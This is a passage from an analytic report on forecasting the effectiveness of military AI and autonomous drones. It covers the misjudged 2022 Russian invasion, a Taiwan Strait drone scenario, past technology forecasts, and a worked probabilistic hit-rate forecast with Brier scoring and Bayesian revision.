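Cohen and O'Brien answer several of the experts' excuses. One was that American warnings had spoiled Russia's surprise. Cohen and O'Brien reply that the warnings came well before the invasion, and the experts had not changed their forecasts in response. Another was that the airborne assault on Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, had almost worked. But a Russian column that drove from the airport into Kyiv, which was full of armed defenders, might have done no better than the troops who fought their way into Mariupol. Some also said that Putin had interfered with a sound military plan. Such interference doesn't explain poor logistics, or columns of armour left exposed to light infantry.

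The mistake affected both the experts' reputations and Western policy. Governments withheld advanced weapons from Ukraine partly because they thought its army was too primitive to use them.

For AI, the main lesson is that modern equipment is weak evidence of ability. Russia's new vehicles and professional soldiers impressed observers before 2022, and a drone swarm on Chinese television could mislead them in the same way. The footage doesn't show whether ordinary units can keep thousands of drones charged and updated, or whether a junior officer may launch them without asking permission. Analysts can also make the opposite error if they see no AI in a country's parades and overlook crews who have learned to use cheap drones well, as Ukraine's did when few people in 2021 had expected it.

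#### The case for the experts

In The National Interest, the political scientist Peter Rutland reports several objections. Some critics say that Cohen and O'Brien are not specialists on Russia and wanted to discredit opponents of full support for Ukraine. That may be true, but the forecasts still failed. Bettina Renz, a specialist on the Russian military, thinks it is unrealistic to expect much more accurate predictions of events in war. Paul Poast, another political scientist, argues that 2022 was not unusual, because wars are always hard to predict.

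Cohen and O'Brien have a good reply to Renz and Poast. If war is so unpredictable, the experts should have been less certain. Many remained confident afterwards. In January 2023 *Foreign Affairs* asked 73 experts whether Ukraine would eventually have to give up territory. They disagreed widely, yet 44 rated their confidence at seven out of ten or higher.

Poast's argument does more damage to the historical comparisons. The report's appendix describes three other wars that conventional wisdom misjudged, which were Japan's against Russia, Italy's in 1940, and the 1991 Gulf War. A list of failures can't show how often experts fail. Rutland cites a better starting point, Richard Ned Lebow's finding that the side that began the war lost 80 percent of the wars since 1945. An analyst starting from that figure would have given Russia about a one-in-five chance of winning, and then needed strong evidence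 to raise it to near certainty.

Rutland also points out that Russia held 18 percent of Ukraine in October 2024. He thinks historians would have called the war a Russian victory if it had ended then. The forecasters were wrong about the first months, but the numbers they relied on became more important as the war went on, because Russia had time to mobilise men and industry. Likewise, counts of drones and factories are of little use for forecasting the first week of a war but much more useful for forecasting its third year, so an analyst should say which period a forecast covers.

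Net assessment would probably have helped in 2022, mainly by making analysts study Ukraine, but it would not have guaranteed a correct answer. Western experts did consider the Russian army as an organisation, and concluded that reform had made it formidable. An analyst who follows the steps knows what to examine but can still misjudge it.

### Autonomous drones in a war over Taiwan

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, told the Washington Post that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. The drones would keep the invaders busy for about a month while other forces arrived. This claim is specific enough to assess. The scenario is a Chinese landing within the next few years, with American and Taiwanese drones attacking the fleet. Success is measured by delay, so the drones could succeed without sinking most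 of the ships. A blockade would need a separate assessment, because China could keep its ships farther out and wait.

#### The organisations

The Pentagon's 2024 report on Chinese military power counts more than 370 warships and submarines in China's navy. The American navy has fewer than 300, spread around the world. Marshall distrusted such counts. Over the years, the Pentagon's reports have also described Chinese complaints that some of the army's own commanders cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. China has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Its forces might therefore use swarms clumsily, or they might value AI more as a substitute for experienced officers. Public evidence doesn't show which is more likely.

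The American side has more combat experience but has had trouble buying drones in quantity. Its Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, was meant to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years but by most accounts delivered hundreds. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth put a single manager in charge of uncrewed systems in July 2026. That could speed up purchases, though it is too early to tell. *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control* (Axios, 2026) reported in September that, six months into the Iran war, the Pentagon had fewer senior leaders and fewer critical weapons than at any other point in Trump's two terms. The Army secretary had just resigned after months of clashes with Hegseth, partly over modernisation.

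Taiwan is the friendly country whose forces outsiders are most likely to neglect, as Ukraine was before 2022. Its drone crews would be the first to launch, so an analyst needs to know how many there are, how often they train at sea, and whether their drones would survive the first missile attack. Marshall also warned against simply adding allies' forces together, since allies may have different interests and may not coordinate well.

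#### The asymmetries

Distance favours China, whose drones can take off from the mainland and cross a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. American bases on Okinawa are more than 600 kilometres from Taipei, and Guam is roughly 2,700. If an analyst drew Marshall's supply lines for small drones, the Chinese line would cover the strait and the American one would stop far short of it, unless the Americans had stored drones on Taiwan beforehand.

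The defenders have the easier targets. An invading army has to cross in ships, which are large, fairly few and easy for a vision model to pick out against water, while Taiwan can hide its launchers in towns and hills. But the ships carry guns, missiles and jammers. A loitering munition with a warhead of a few kilograms will not sink a landing ship, though it may wreck the radar or bridge.

The sea also makes navigation harder, because open water has no landmarks to compare with a stored map. A drone flying hundreds of kilometres under jamming will drift off course and must then search a wide area for its target. Chinese drones have a shorter crossing, and their targets on Taiwan are on land that China has had years to photograph.

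#### The trends

China makes most of the world's small commercial drones and many of the parts in other countries' models, so in a long war it could probably replace its losses faster than the United States. American stocks have fallen. Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats*, described an official report to Congress that masked depleted arsenals. Neither Tucker's article nor the Axios report covers China's stocks, which are secret, so they show only that the American position has weakened in absolute terms.

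#### What would change the balance

In January 2023 CSIS published the results of a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which its staff had played 24 times. Taiwan survived in most runs, but the allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The Americans used up their long-range anti-ship missiles within the first week. The study named four conditions for success: Taiwan's army has to resist, its weapons have to be on the island before the war starts, the United States has to be able to fight from bases in Japan, and the United States has to have plenty of missiles that can hit the invasion fleet from beyond the reach of Chinese defences. Better drones could help with the last condition and slightly with the first, but they would not help secure Japan's consent to the use of its bases.

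The game shares the weaknesses of other combat models, but a simple calculation also shows how much the drones' location matters. In an invented example, the defenders own 3,000 anti-ship drones, and 20 percent are within range when the landing begins. Of those 600, 30 percent get past the fleet's defences, and 60 percent of those hit a ship, which makes 108 hits. If it takes four hits to stop a ship, the drones stop 27 ships. Raising the hit rate to 90 percent would stop about 40, whereas having 60 percent of the drones within range at the start would stop 81. Chinese missiles would destroy some of the drones stored on the island, so the real gain would be smaller, but even a perfect hit rate would stop only 45 ships.

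The table sorts some of the claims by how much they matter in this situation.

| Claim | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One Chinese soldier can control more than 200 drones | Low | China could post thousands of operators along its own coast |
| Chinese swarms can finish a mission with "zero signal" | High | Jamming would be one of Taiwan's main defences |
| Anduril's uncrewed jet flies farther than crewed fighters | High | American aircraft have to come from distant bases |
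| A munition hits 80 percent of vehicles in Ukraine | Low | Ships are easier to find but harder to stop |
| A drone can find a ship after a long flight without satellite navigation | High | Without this, most drones launched from outside Taiwan would miss the fleet |
| Either side owns a certain number of drones | Low for the first week, high after a few months | At first only drones already within range can fight |

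On this evidence, autonomous drones could delay a landing if Taiwan has thousands of suitable ones in protected storage and crews who have practised with them. If most are still in American warehouses, the month-long delay Paparo wants is unlikely. The number stored on the island is therefore a better indicator than any company's hit rate.

### Judging a method that has no score

The strongest complaint about net assessment is that nobody can tell whether its practitioners are any good. Events can show that a predicted hit rate was wrong, but they can seldom clearly contradict an essay about asymmetries and trends. Secrecy makes the work even harder to judge. The New York Times (2025) quotes Eliot Cohen, who later co-wrote the report on 2022, as writing in 2019 that many of the Pentagon office's products were highly classified and that some "went to only one or two consumers." The office's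 work also did not always produce tangible results for the armed forces.

The office's defenders answer that its job was to find questions the rest of the Pentagon had missed. Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked there, credits it with contrarian analysis that anticipated China's military challenge by decades. Defenders also say that during the Cold War its work encouraged the United States to exploit the Soviet Union's fear of air attack and so draw Soviet money into air defences. A study that changes what a government does can be worth the money even if nobody can score it, and $20 million a year is very little by Pentagon standards.

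That answer is a better argument for the office's budget than for its accuracy. Former staff tend to remember the successes, and the failures may still be classified. Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to spend on air defence, so it is hard to say how much of that spending resulted from the office's work.

Cohen and O'Brien want outsiders to "keep book" on analysts by recording their predictions and confronting them with their errors. Net assessors could make this possible without giving up their method. Its last step is already to identify the developments that would change the balance, and many of these can be counted, such as drones delivered to Taiwan, trained crews, or exercises held under jamming. If assessors predicted a number and a date for each, readers could later check whether they had understood the two forces.

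## Writing the forecast as probabilities and revising it

A prediction that contains a number and a date can be checked afterwards, but people seldom check. The few who have checked old predictions about weapons found them more accurate than their reputation suggests, at least about what engineers would be able to build.

### How well military technology forecasts have done

The largest of these checks, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), collected 81 statements from the 1990s about the technology of 2020. The sources included an Army study project, a magazine article and a military adventure novel. Ten senior Army technologists graded the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Statements about information technologies, such as sensors, networks and electronic warfare,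 averaged 0.87, while statements about physical technologies, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any advanced country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti deliberately did not require technology readiness level 9, proof in real missions, because whether a war breaks out is not a measure of engineering progress. One of the 81 statements was that swarms of loitering munitions would be able to destroy numerous ground targets. Under this rule, it could count as entirely true even if no such swarm had hit a target in combat.

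Some of the statements were also easy, such as the one that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. An earlier, much stricter study that Kott and Perconti cite counted a technology forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted date. It found that 14 percent of forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded. The 0.76 also doesn't reflect developments the forecasters missed. Someone who predicted only obvious developments could score close to 1 without mentioning the weapon that decided the next war. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study.

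In 2000, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution predicted whether each of 29 technologies would change moderately, fast or in a revolutionary way by 2020. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, he left 19 of those ratings unchanged, lowered seven, raised three, and gave himself an A-minus.

The grade looks generous once the ratings are separated by predicted pace of change. Of the 19 that stood, 17 were predictions of moderate change, for things like ships, fuels and armour, and the other two were for computer hardware and software. O'Hanlon had expected fast change in eight technologies, but seven changed more slowly and change in robotics was revolutionary. He attributes the miss on robotics to small, cheap computers being combined with other technologies, and to the wars after 2001, which gave armed forces an urgent reason to use drones.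 The two records also overlap, because his book supplied more of Kott and Perconti's statements than any other source.

Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, argues that performance figures may be even easier to forecast than features. The energy that a soldier, gun or tank can direct at a target, relative to its weight, has doubled about every 15 years since the 1830s. But a hit rate depends on what the enemy does, while a gun's muzzle energy does not. O'Hanlon, in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, likewise concludes that it was harder to predict what armed forces would do with new technology than what scientists would invent. On this record, an analyst can be fairly confident that a promised recognition model will exist, but not about what it will hit.

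### Recent forecasts about military AI

The forecasts published in 2025 and 2026 are mostly too vague to score or not yet due. In Breaking Defense's *What to expect from military AI in 2030* (2025), experts suggested that the biggest breakthroughs may come in logistics, intelligence and decision-making, not from "killer robots". That is plausible, but they gave no measure of "biggest", so nobody could show in 2030 that the forecast was wrong.

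*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. The median respondent expected AI with human-level ability in every field by 2032 and saw a 33 percent chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years. Those forecasts can be scored in the 2030s. Respondents also ranked decision cycles too fast for human command as the top military risk, but that ranking cannot be checked against an outcome. They were a convenience sample recruited through professional networks. Their written comments are more useful to an analyst. Several said that the government has no independent way to test AI systems and takes companies' claims on faith, and that officials overrate AI in some areas and underrate it in others.

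In May 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus asked when a member of the G-20 group of large economies would first field lethal AI weapons that need no human decision. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of May 2031, with a 25 percent chance that it would happen before late April 2029. Russia belongs to the G-20, and Ukrainian officials say that a Russian drone with no link to its operator killed three people in July 2026. If that attack counts, it came almost three years before the 2029 date. Whether it counts depends on whether "field" includes using one experimental drone or only equipping ordinary units with the weapon.

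None of these forecasts has been scored yet, and none is about how often an AI-enabled weapon will hit its target, so anyone who wants that forecast has to make it.

### A complete forecast for an invented munition

In this invented example, a munition hit 18 targets in 20 realistic trials, counting every launch by ordinary soldiers. The question is what share of the missions that commanders order in the first six months of a war will end in a hit.

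**Test rate.** Twenty shots leave a lot of uncertainty about the true rate. If every true rate seemed equally likely before the trials, the median estimate afterwards is 87 percent, with a 10 percent chance that the true rate is below 77 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is above 95 percent.

The starting range for the test-to-war ratio of a munition with realistic trials is 0.5 to 0.9, with 0.7 in the middle. The ratio here covers only the first weeks of fighting, because a ratio taken from a long war such as Vietnam already includes some of the enemy's adaptation, and adding a separate allowance for decay would count that adaptation twice.

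**Availability.** A flat battery, outdated software or fog can keep a munition from being used. Jajcay's drone team hit with 43 percent of the sorties it flew but only 20 to 30 percent of those requested, which implies that it flew 47 to 70 percent of the sorties requested. A regular army with a purpose-built munition should manage somewhat better, so the range, which is a judgement, is 55 to 85 percent, with 70 in the middle.

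If the hit rate has a half-life of three months, the decay formula gives a six-month average of 54 percent of the starting rate with no software updates, 72 percent with updates that fully restore it every three months, and 89 percent with updates that fully restore it every month.

Multiplying the four middle values gives 0.87 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.72 ≈ 0.31. To get a range, the analyst gives each low and high value a weight of 30 percent and each middle value 40 percent, a common shortcut for inputs stated as 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Four inputs with three values each make 81 combinations. For each combination, a spreadsheet can multiply the four values together and, separately, their four weights. It can then sort the results from lowest to highest and add up the weights in that order. The running total passes 10 percent at a result of 0.18, 50 percent at 0.29, and 90 percent at 0.46.

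| Percentile | Missions ending in a hit | Missions needed for 100 hits |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 18% | about 560 |
| 50th | 29% | about 340 |
| 90th | 46% | about 220 |

A planner who used the 90 percent from the trials would have ordered 111 missions to get the same 100 hits. The true range is probably a little wider than the table's, because the calculation treats the inputs as independent. An enemy who is good at jamming, for example, would lower both the starting ratio and the share of it that survives.

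### Which input matters, and what another test is worth

Changing one input at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows where the uncertainty comes from.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Missions ending in a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate in trials | 77% | 87% | 95% | 27–34% |
| Test-to-war ratio | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 22–39% |
| Availability | 55% | 70% | 85% | 24–37% |
| Share surviving decay | 54% | 72% | 89% | 23–38% |

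The test-to-war ratio affects the forecast most, with decay and availability close behind. The trial result, the figure in the brochure, affects it least, so more launches on the same test range would add very little. If the army knew that the test rate was exactly 87 percent, the forecast would still run from 18 to 46 percent. If it knew instead that the test-to-war ratio was exactly 0.7, the forecast would run from 20 to 41 percent.

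A test is worth running only if its result could change a decision. Suppose the army already owns an older munition that hits on 27 percent of missions. The new one averages about 30 percent across all 81 combinations, so the army would buy it. Further range shots could hardly change that choice, because even if they showed that the new munition's true test rate was only 77 percent, it would still average 27 percent and tie with the old one.

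A trial against a team that is free to jam, hide and use decoys could change the army's choice. If it showed that the ratio was 0.5, the new munition's average would fall to about 22 percent and the army would keep the old one, which would get about five more hits per 100 missions. There is a 30 percent chance of that result, so the trial is worth up to 16 hits per 1,000 missions (0.3 × 53). Without the trial, the army would have to launch about 37 more munitions to get those hits. Both figures are upper limits, because 20 shots can't reveal the ratio exactly. A 20-shot trial uses up 20 munitions, plus range time and staff, so it would probably not be worth running if the army planned only a few hundred missions, but it would be well worth running for 10,000.

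### Questions that events can settle

The forecaster next turns the percentiles into questions that someone else could answer without consulting the forecaster. The dates below assume an invented war that begins on 1 March 2027. The first three probabilities come from the 81 combinations and are rounded to the nearest five percentage points.

| Question | Probability | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
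| Will at least 20% of missions ordered by 31 August end in a hit? | 80% | Mission logs and stock records, checked against video by a unit that does not fly the munition |
| At least 30%? | 45% | The same |
| At least 40%? | 20% | The same |
| Will crews at the front have a new software version by 31 May? | 70% | The version number recorded at each launch |

An outsider can't see mission logs, so a public forecast has to include the chance that anyone publishes the answer. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked professional forecasters whether the United States or China would build neural networks into nuclear command systems by 2028, counting only cases that became public by 2038. One forecaster gave China a 70 percent chance of doing so and the United States 60 percent, but put the chance of it becoming public, if it happened, at 15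 percent for China and 35 percent for the United States. The probability of a "yes" was therefore about 10 percent for China and 21 percent for the United States, even though the forecaster thought China more likely to do it. If the army in the example had a 40 percent chance of publishing its figures, an outsider should give about 18 percent to a published hit rate of at least 30 percent (0.45 × 0.4), and most of the chance of a "no" would come from the army not publishing.

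Definitions can be hard to apply even when the facts are public. The same forecasters debated at length whether the 2020 clash between Indian and Chinese troops in the Galwan Valley would have met their definition of Chinese military action in contested territory, because the exact location was uncertain. A question about hits similarly needs to specify how to count near-misses and vehicles that another weapon had already disabled.

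### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. If 26 percent of missions have ended in a hit by 31 August, the answers to the first three questions are yes, no and no.

| Forecaster | At least 20% | At least 30% | At least 40% | Average score |
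|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked forecast | 80% | 45% | 20% | 0.09 |
| Always 50 percent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Dismisses the weapon | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.27 |
| Believes the brochure | 99% | 97% | 95% | 0.61 |

The believer and the sceptic both scored worse than someone who assigned 50 percent to every outcome. Such scores are normal. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 probability estimates by nearly 1,900 military and civilian officials from NATO countries and their partners. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and assigning 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, which is better. Statements they thought 90 percent likely were true about 57 percent of the time, and when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The surveys mostly asked about facts and took little effort, so they measured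 quick intuition rather than staff work. However, the officials were even more overconfident on questions about future events.

A short warning about overconfidence seems to improve forecasts. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Friedman also found that people tend to overestimate the probability of whatever statement they are shown. When he gave half of a group one version of a question and the other half its opposite, the two average probabilities added up to 110 percent instead of 100. An office can run the same check by asking one colleague how likely the munition is to reach 30 percent and another how likely it is to fall short.

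One war provides little evidence of a forecaster's skill. The three questions above all depend on a single hit rate, so they amount to roughly one result. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, make the general point that one outcome can't separate a good forecast of 70 percent from a poor one of 60 percent. If the true probability is 70 percent for every question, the better forecaster needs about 230 independent questions to have a 95 percent chance of the better score. Nobody will ever have 230 new weapons to forecast, so analysts can collect that many answers only by asking smaller questions more often, about delivery dates, software updates, test results and monthly hit rates.

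### Revising after the first 15 launches

Suppose six of the munition's first 15 launches in the war hit, according to a count the analyst trusts. That is enough evidence to revise the forecast but not to replace it, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. For each hypothesis, the analyst multiplies its probability before the evidence by the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

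Each hypothesis here is a different test-to-war ratio multiplied by the middle test rate of 87 percent. The analyst leaves out availability because these are launches, not missions ordered. The earlier forecast did not allow for a failure like that of the air-to-air missiles in Vietnam, so the analyst now gives a ratio of 0.2 a probability of 5 percent and reduces the other probabilities in proportion.

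| Ratio | Hit rate | Probability before | Chance of 6 hits in 15 | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 5% | 2.3% | 0.11% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 28.5% | 19.7% | 5.6% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 61% | 38% | 5.4% | 2.0% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 78% | 28.5% | 0.1% | 0.04% | under 1% |

The products add up to about 7.8 percent, and 5.6 divided by 7.8 is 72 percent. The expected hit rate for early launches falls from 59 to 48 percent, not to the observed 40, because the estimate still gives some weight to the trials and the history of earlier weapons. Rerunning the 81-combination calculation with the new probabilities for the ratio lowers the six-month forecast from 18, 29 and 46 percent to about 15, 23 and 34 percent.

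Two hits in 15 would have raised the probability of a Vietnam-like failure from 5 to about 81 percent. An analyst who had left that row out would have given such a failure zero probability, which no test result could raise. The revision should be much smaller if one crew fired all 15 on a single day under one jammer.

### Reports from people with a stake

Counts from the front usually come from people who want a particular answer, though they need not be lying. In *Modern Solution, Ancient Problem*, DeWees (2018) describes how people asked what effect an attack had tend to answer an easier question instead, such as what effect they or their superiors wanted it to have. He hoped that AI could measure effects without this bias, but warned that software trained only on successes would be biased too.

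An analyst can use Bayes' rule to weigh such reports by estimating how much more likely each one would be if the weapon were good than if it were poor. Suppose a maker would announce excellent performance 95 percent of the time if its weapon were good and 80 percent of the time if it were poor. The announcement would raise the analyst's belief that the weapon is good from 50 to only 54 percent. Now suppose a brigade that receives the munition free would ask to stop receiving it 5 percent of the time if it were good and 40 percent of the time if it were poor. That request would lower the analyst's belief from 50 to 11 percent. These percentages are guesses, but writing them down forces the analyst to say why one report should count for more than another.

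When an interested party publishes an actual count, the analyst needs to correct it for bias and then adjust its weight. Suppose a company reports 12 hits in 15 launches and probably left out half of its misses. Adding the three omitted misses lowers the estimated hit rate from 80 percent to 67 percent, or 12 out of 18. An analyst who is unsure of that correction can then treat the 18 launches as if they were six, with four hits, before applying Bayes' rule. Reducing the weight without adding the omitted misses would leave the hit rate at 80 percent.

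### Common errors

Separate discounts for the ratio, availability and decay work better than one discount for everything. Halving every claim would have been about right for the Tomahawk in 1991, but far too small a discount for the Sparrow in Vietnam and far too large for the Sparrow in 1991. A hit rate measured under free jamming with ordinary crews already reflects much of the gap between test and war, so it needs a smaller discount. Applying the discounts separately takes a few minutes longer but shows which of them the trials have already covered.

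A weapon's combat debut is also weak evidence of how well it works, though many people treat it as proof. A munition that hits only 17 percent of the time has a 94 percent chance of at least one hit in its first 15 launches. Its maker will almost certainly have a video of a hit to show, as would the maker of a good munition, so the video is almost no help in estimating the hit rate. It does show that the munition can work in combat, which can be new information about a type of weapon that has never been used before.

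The opposite error is scepticism that never updates. After reading about many failed drones, an analyst may conclude that such claims are always hype and stop looking at new counts. A sceptic can start from a very low probability and still learn. If an analyst gives a 1 percent chance that the true hit rate is 78 percent and a 99 percent chance that it is 44 percent, a trustworthy count of 12 hits in 15 should raise the first probability to about 37 percent. A second count like it should raise it to 97 percent. O'Hanlon underrated robotics even though he had expected fast progress, and drones have changed quickly since then. Doubts based on the HX-2's results in 2025 or the Lancet's in early 2024 therefore need checking against newer counts.
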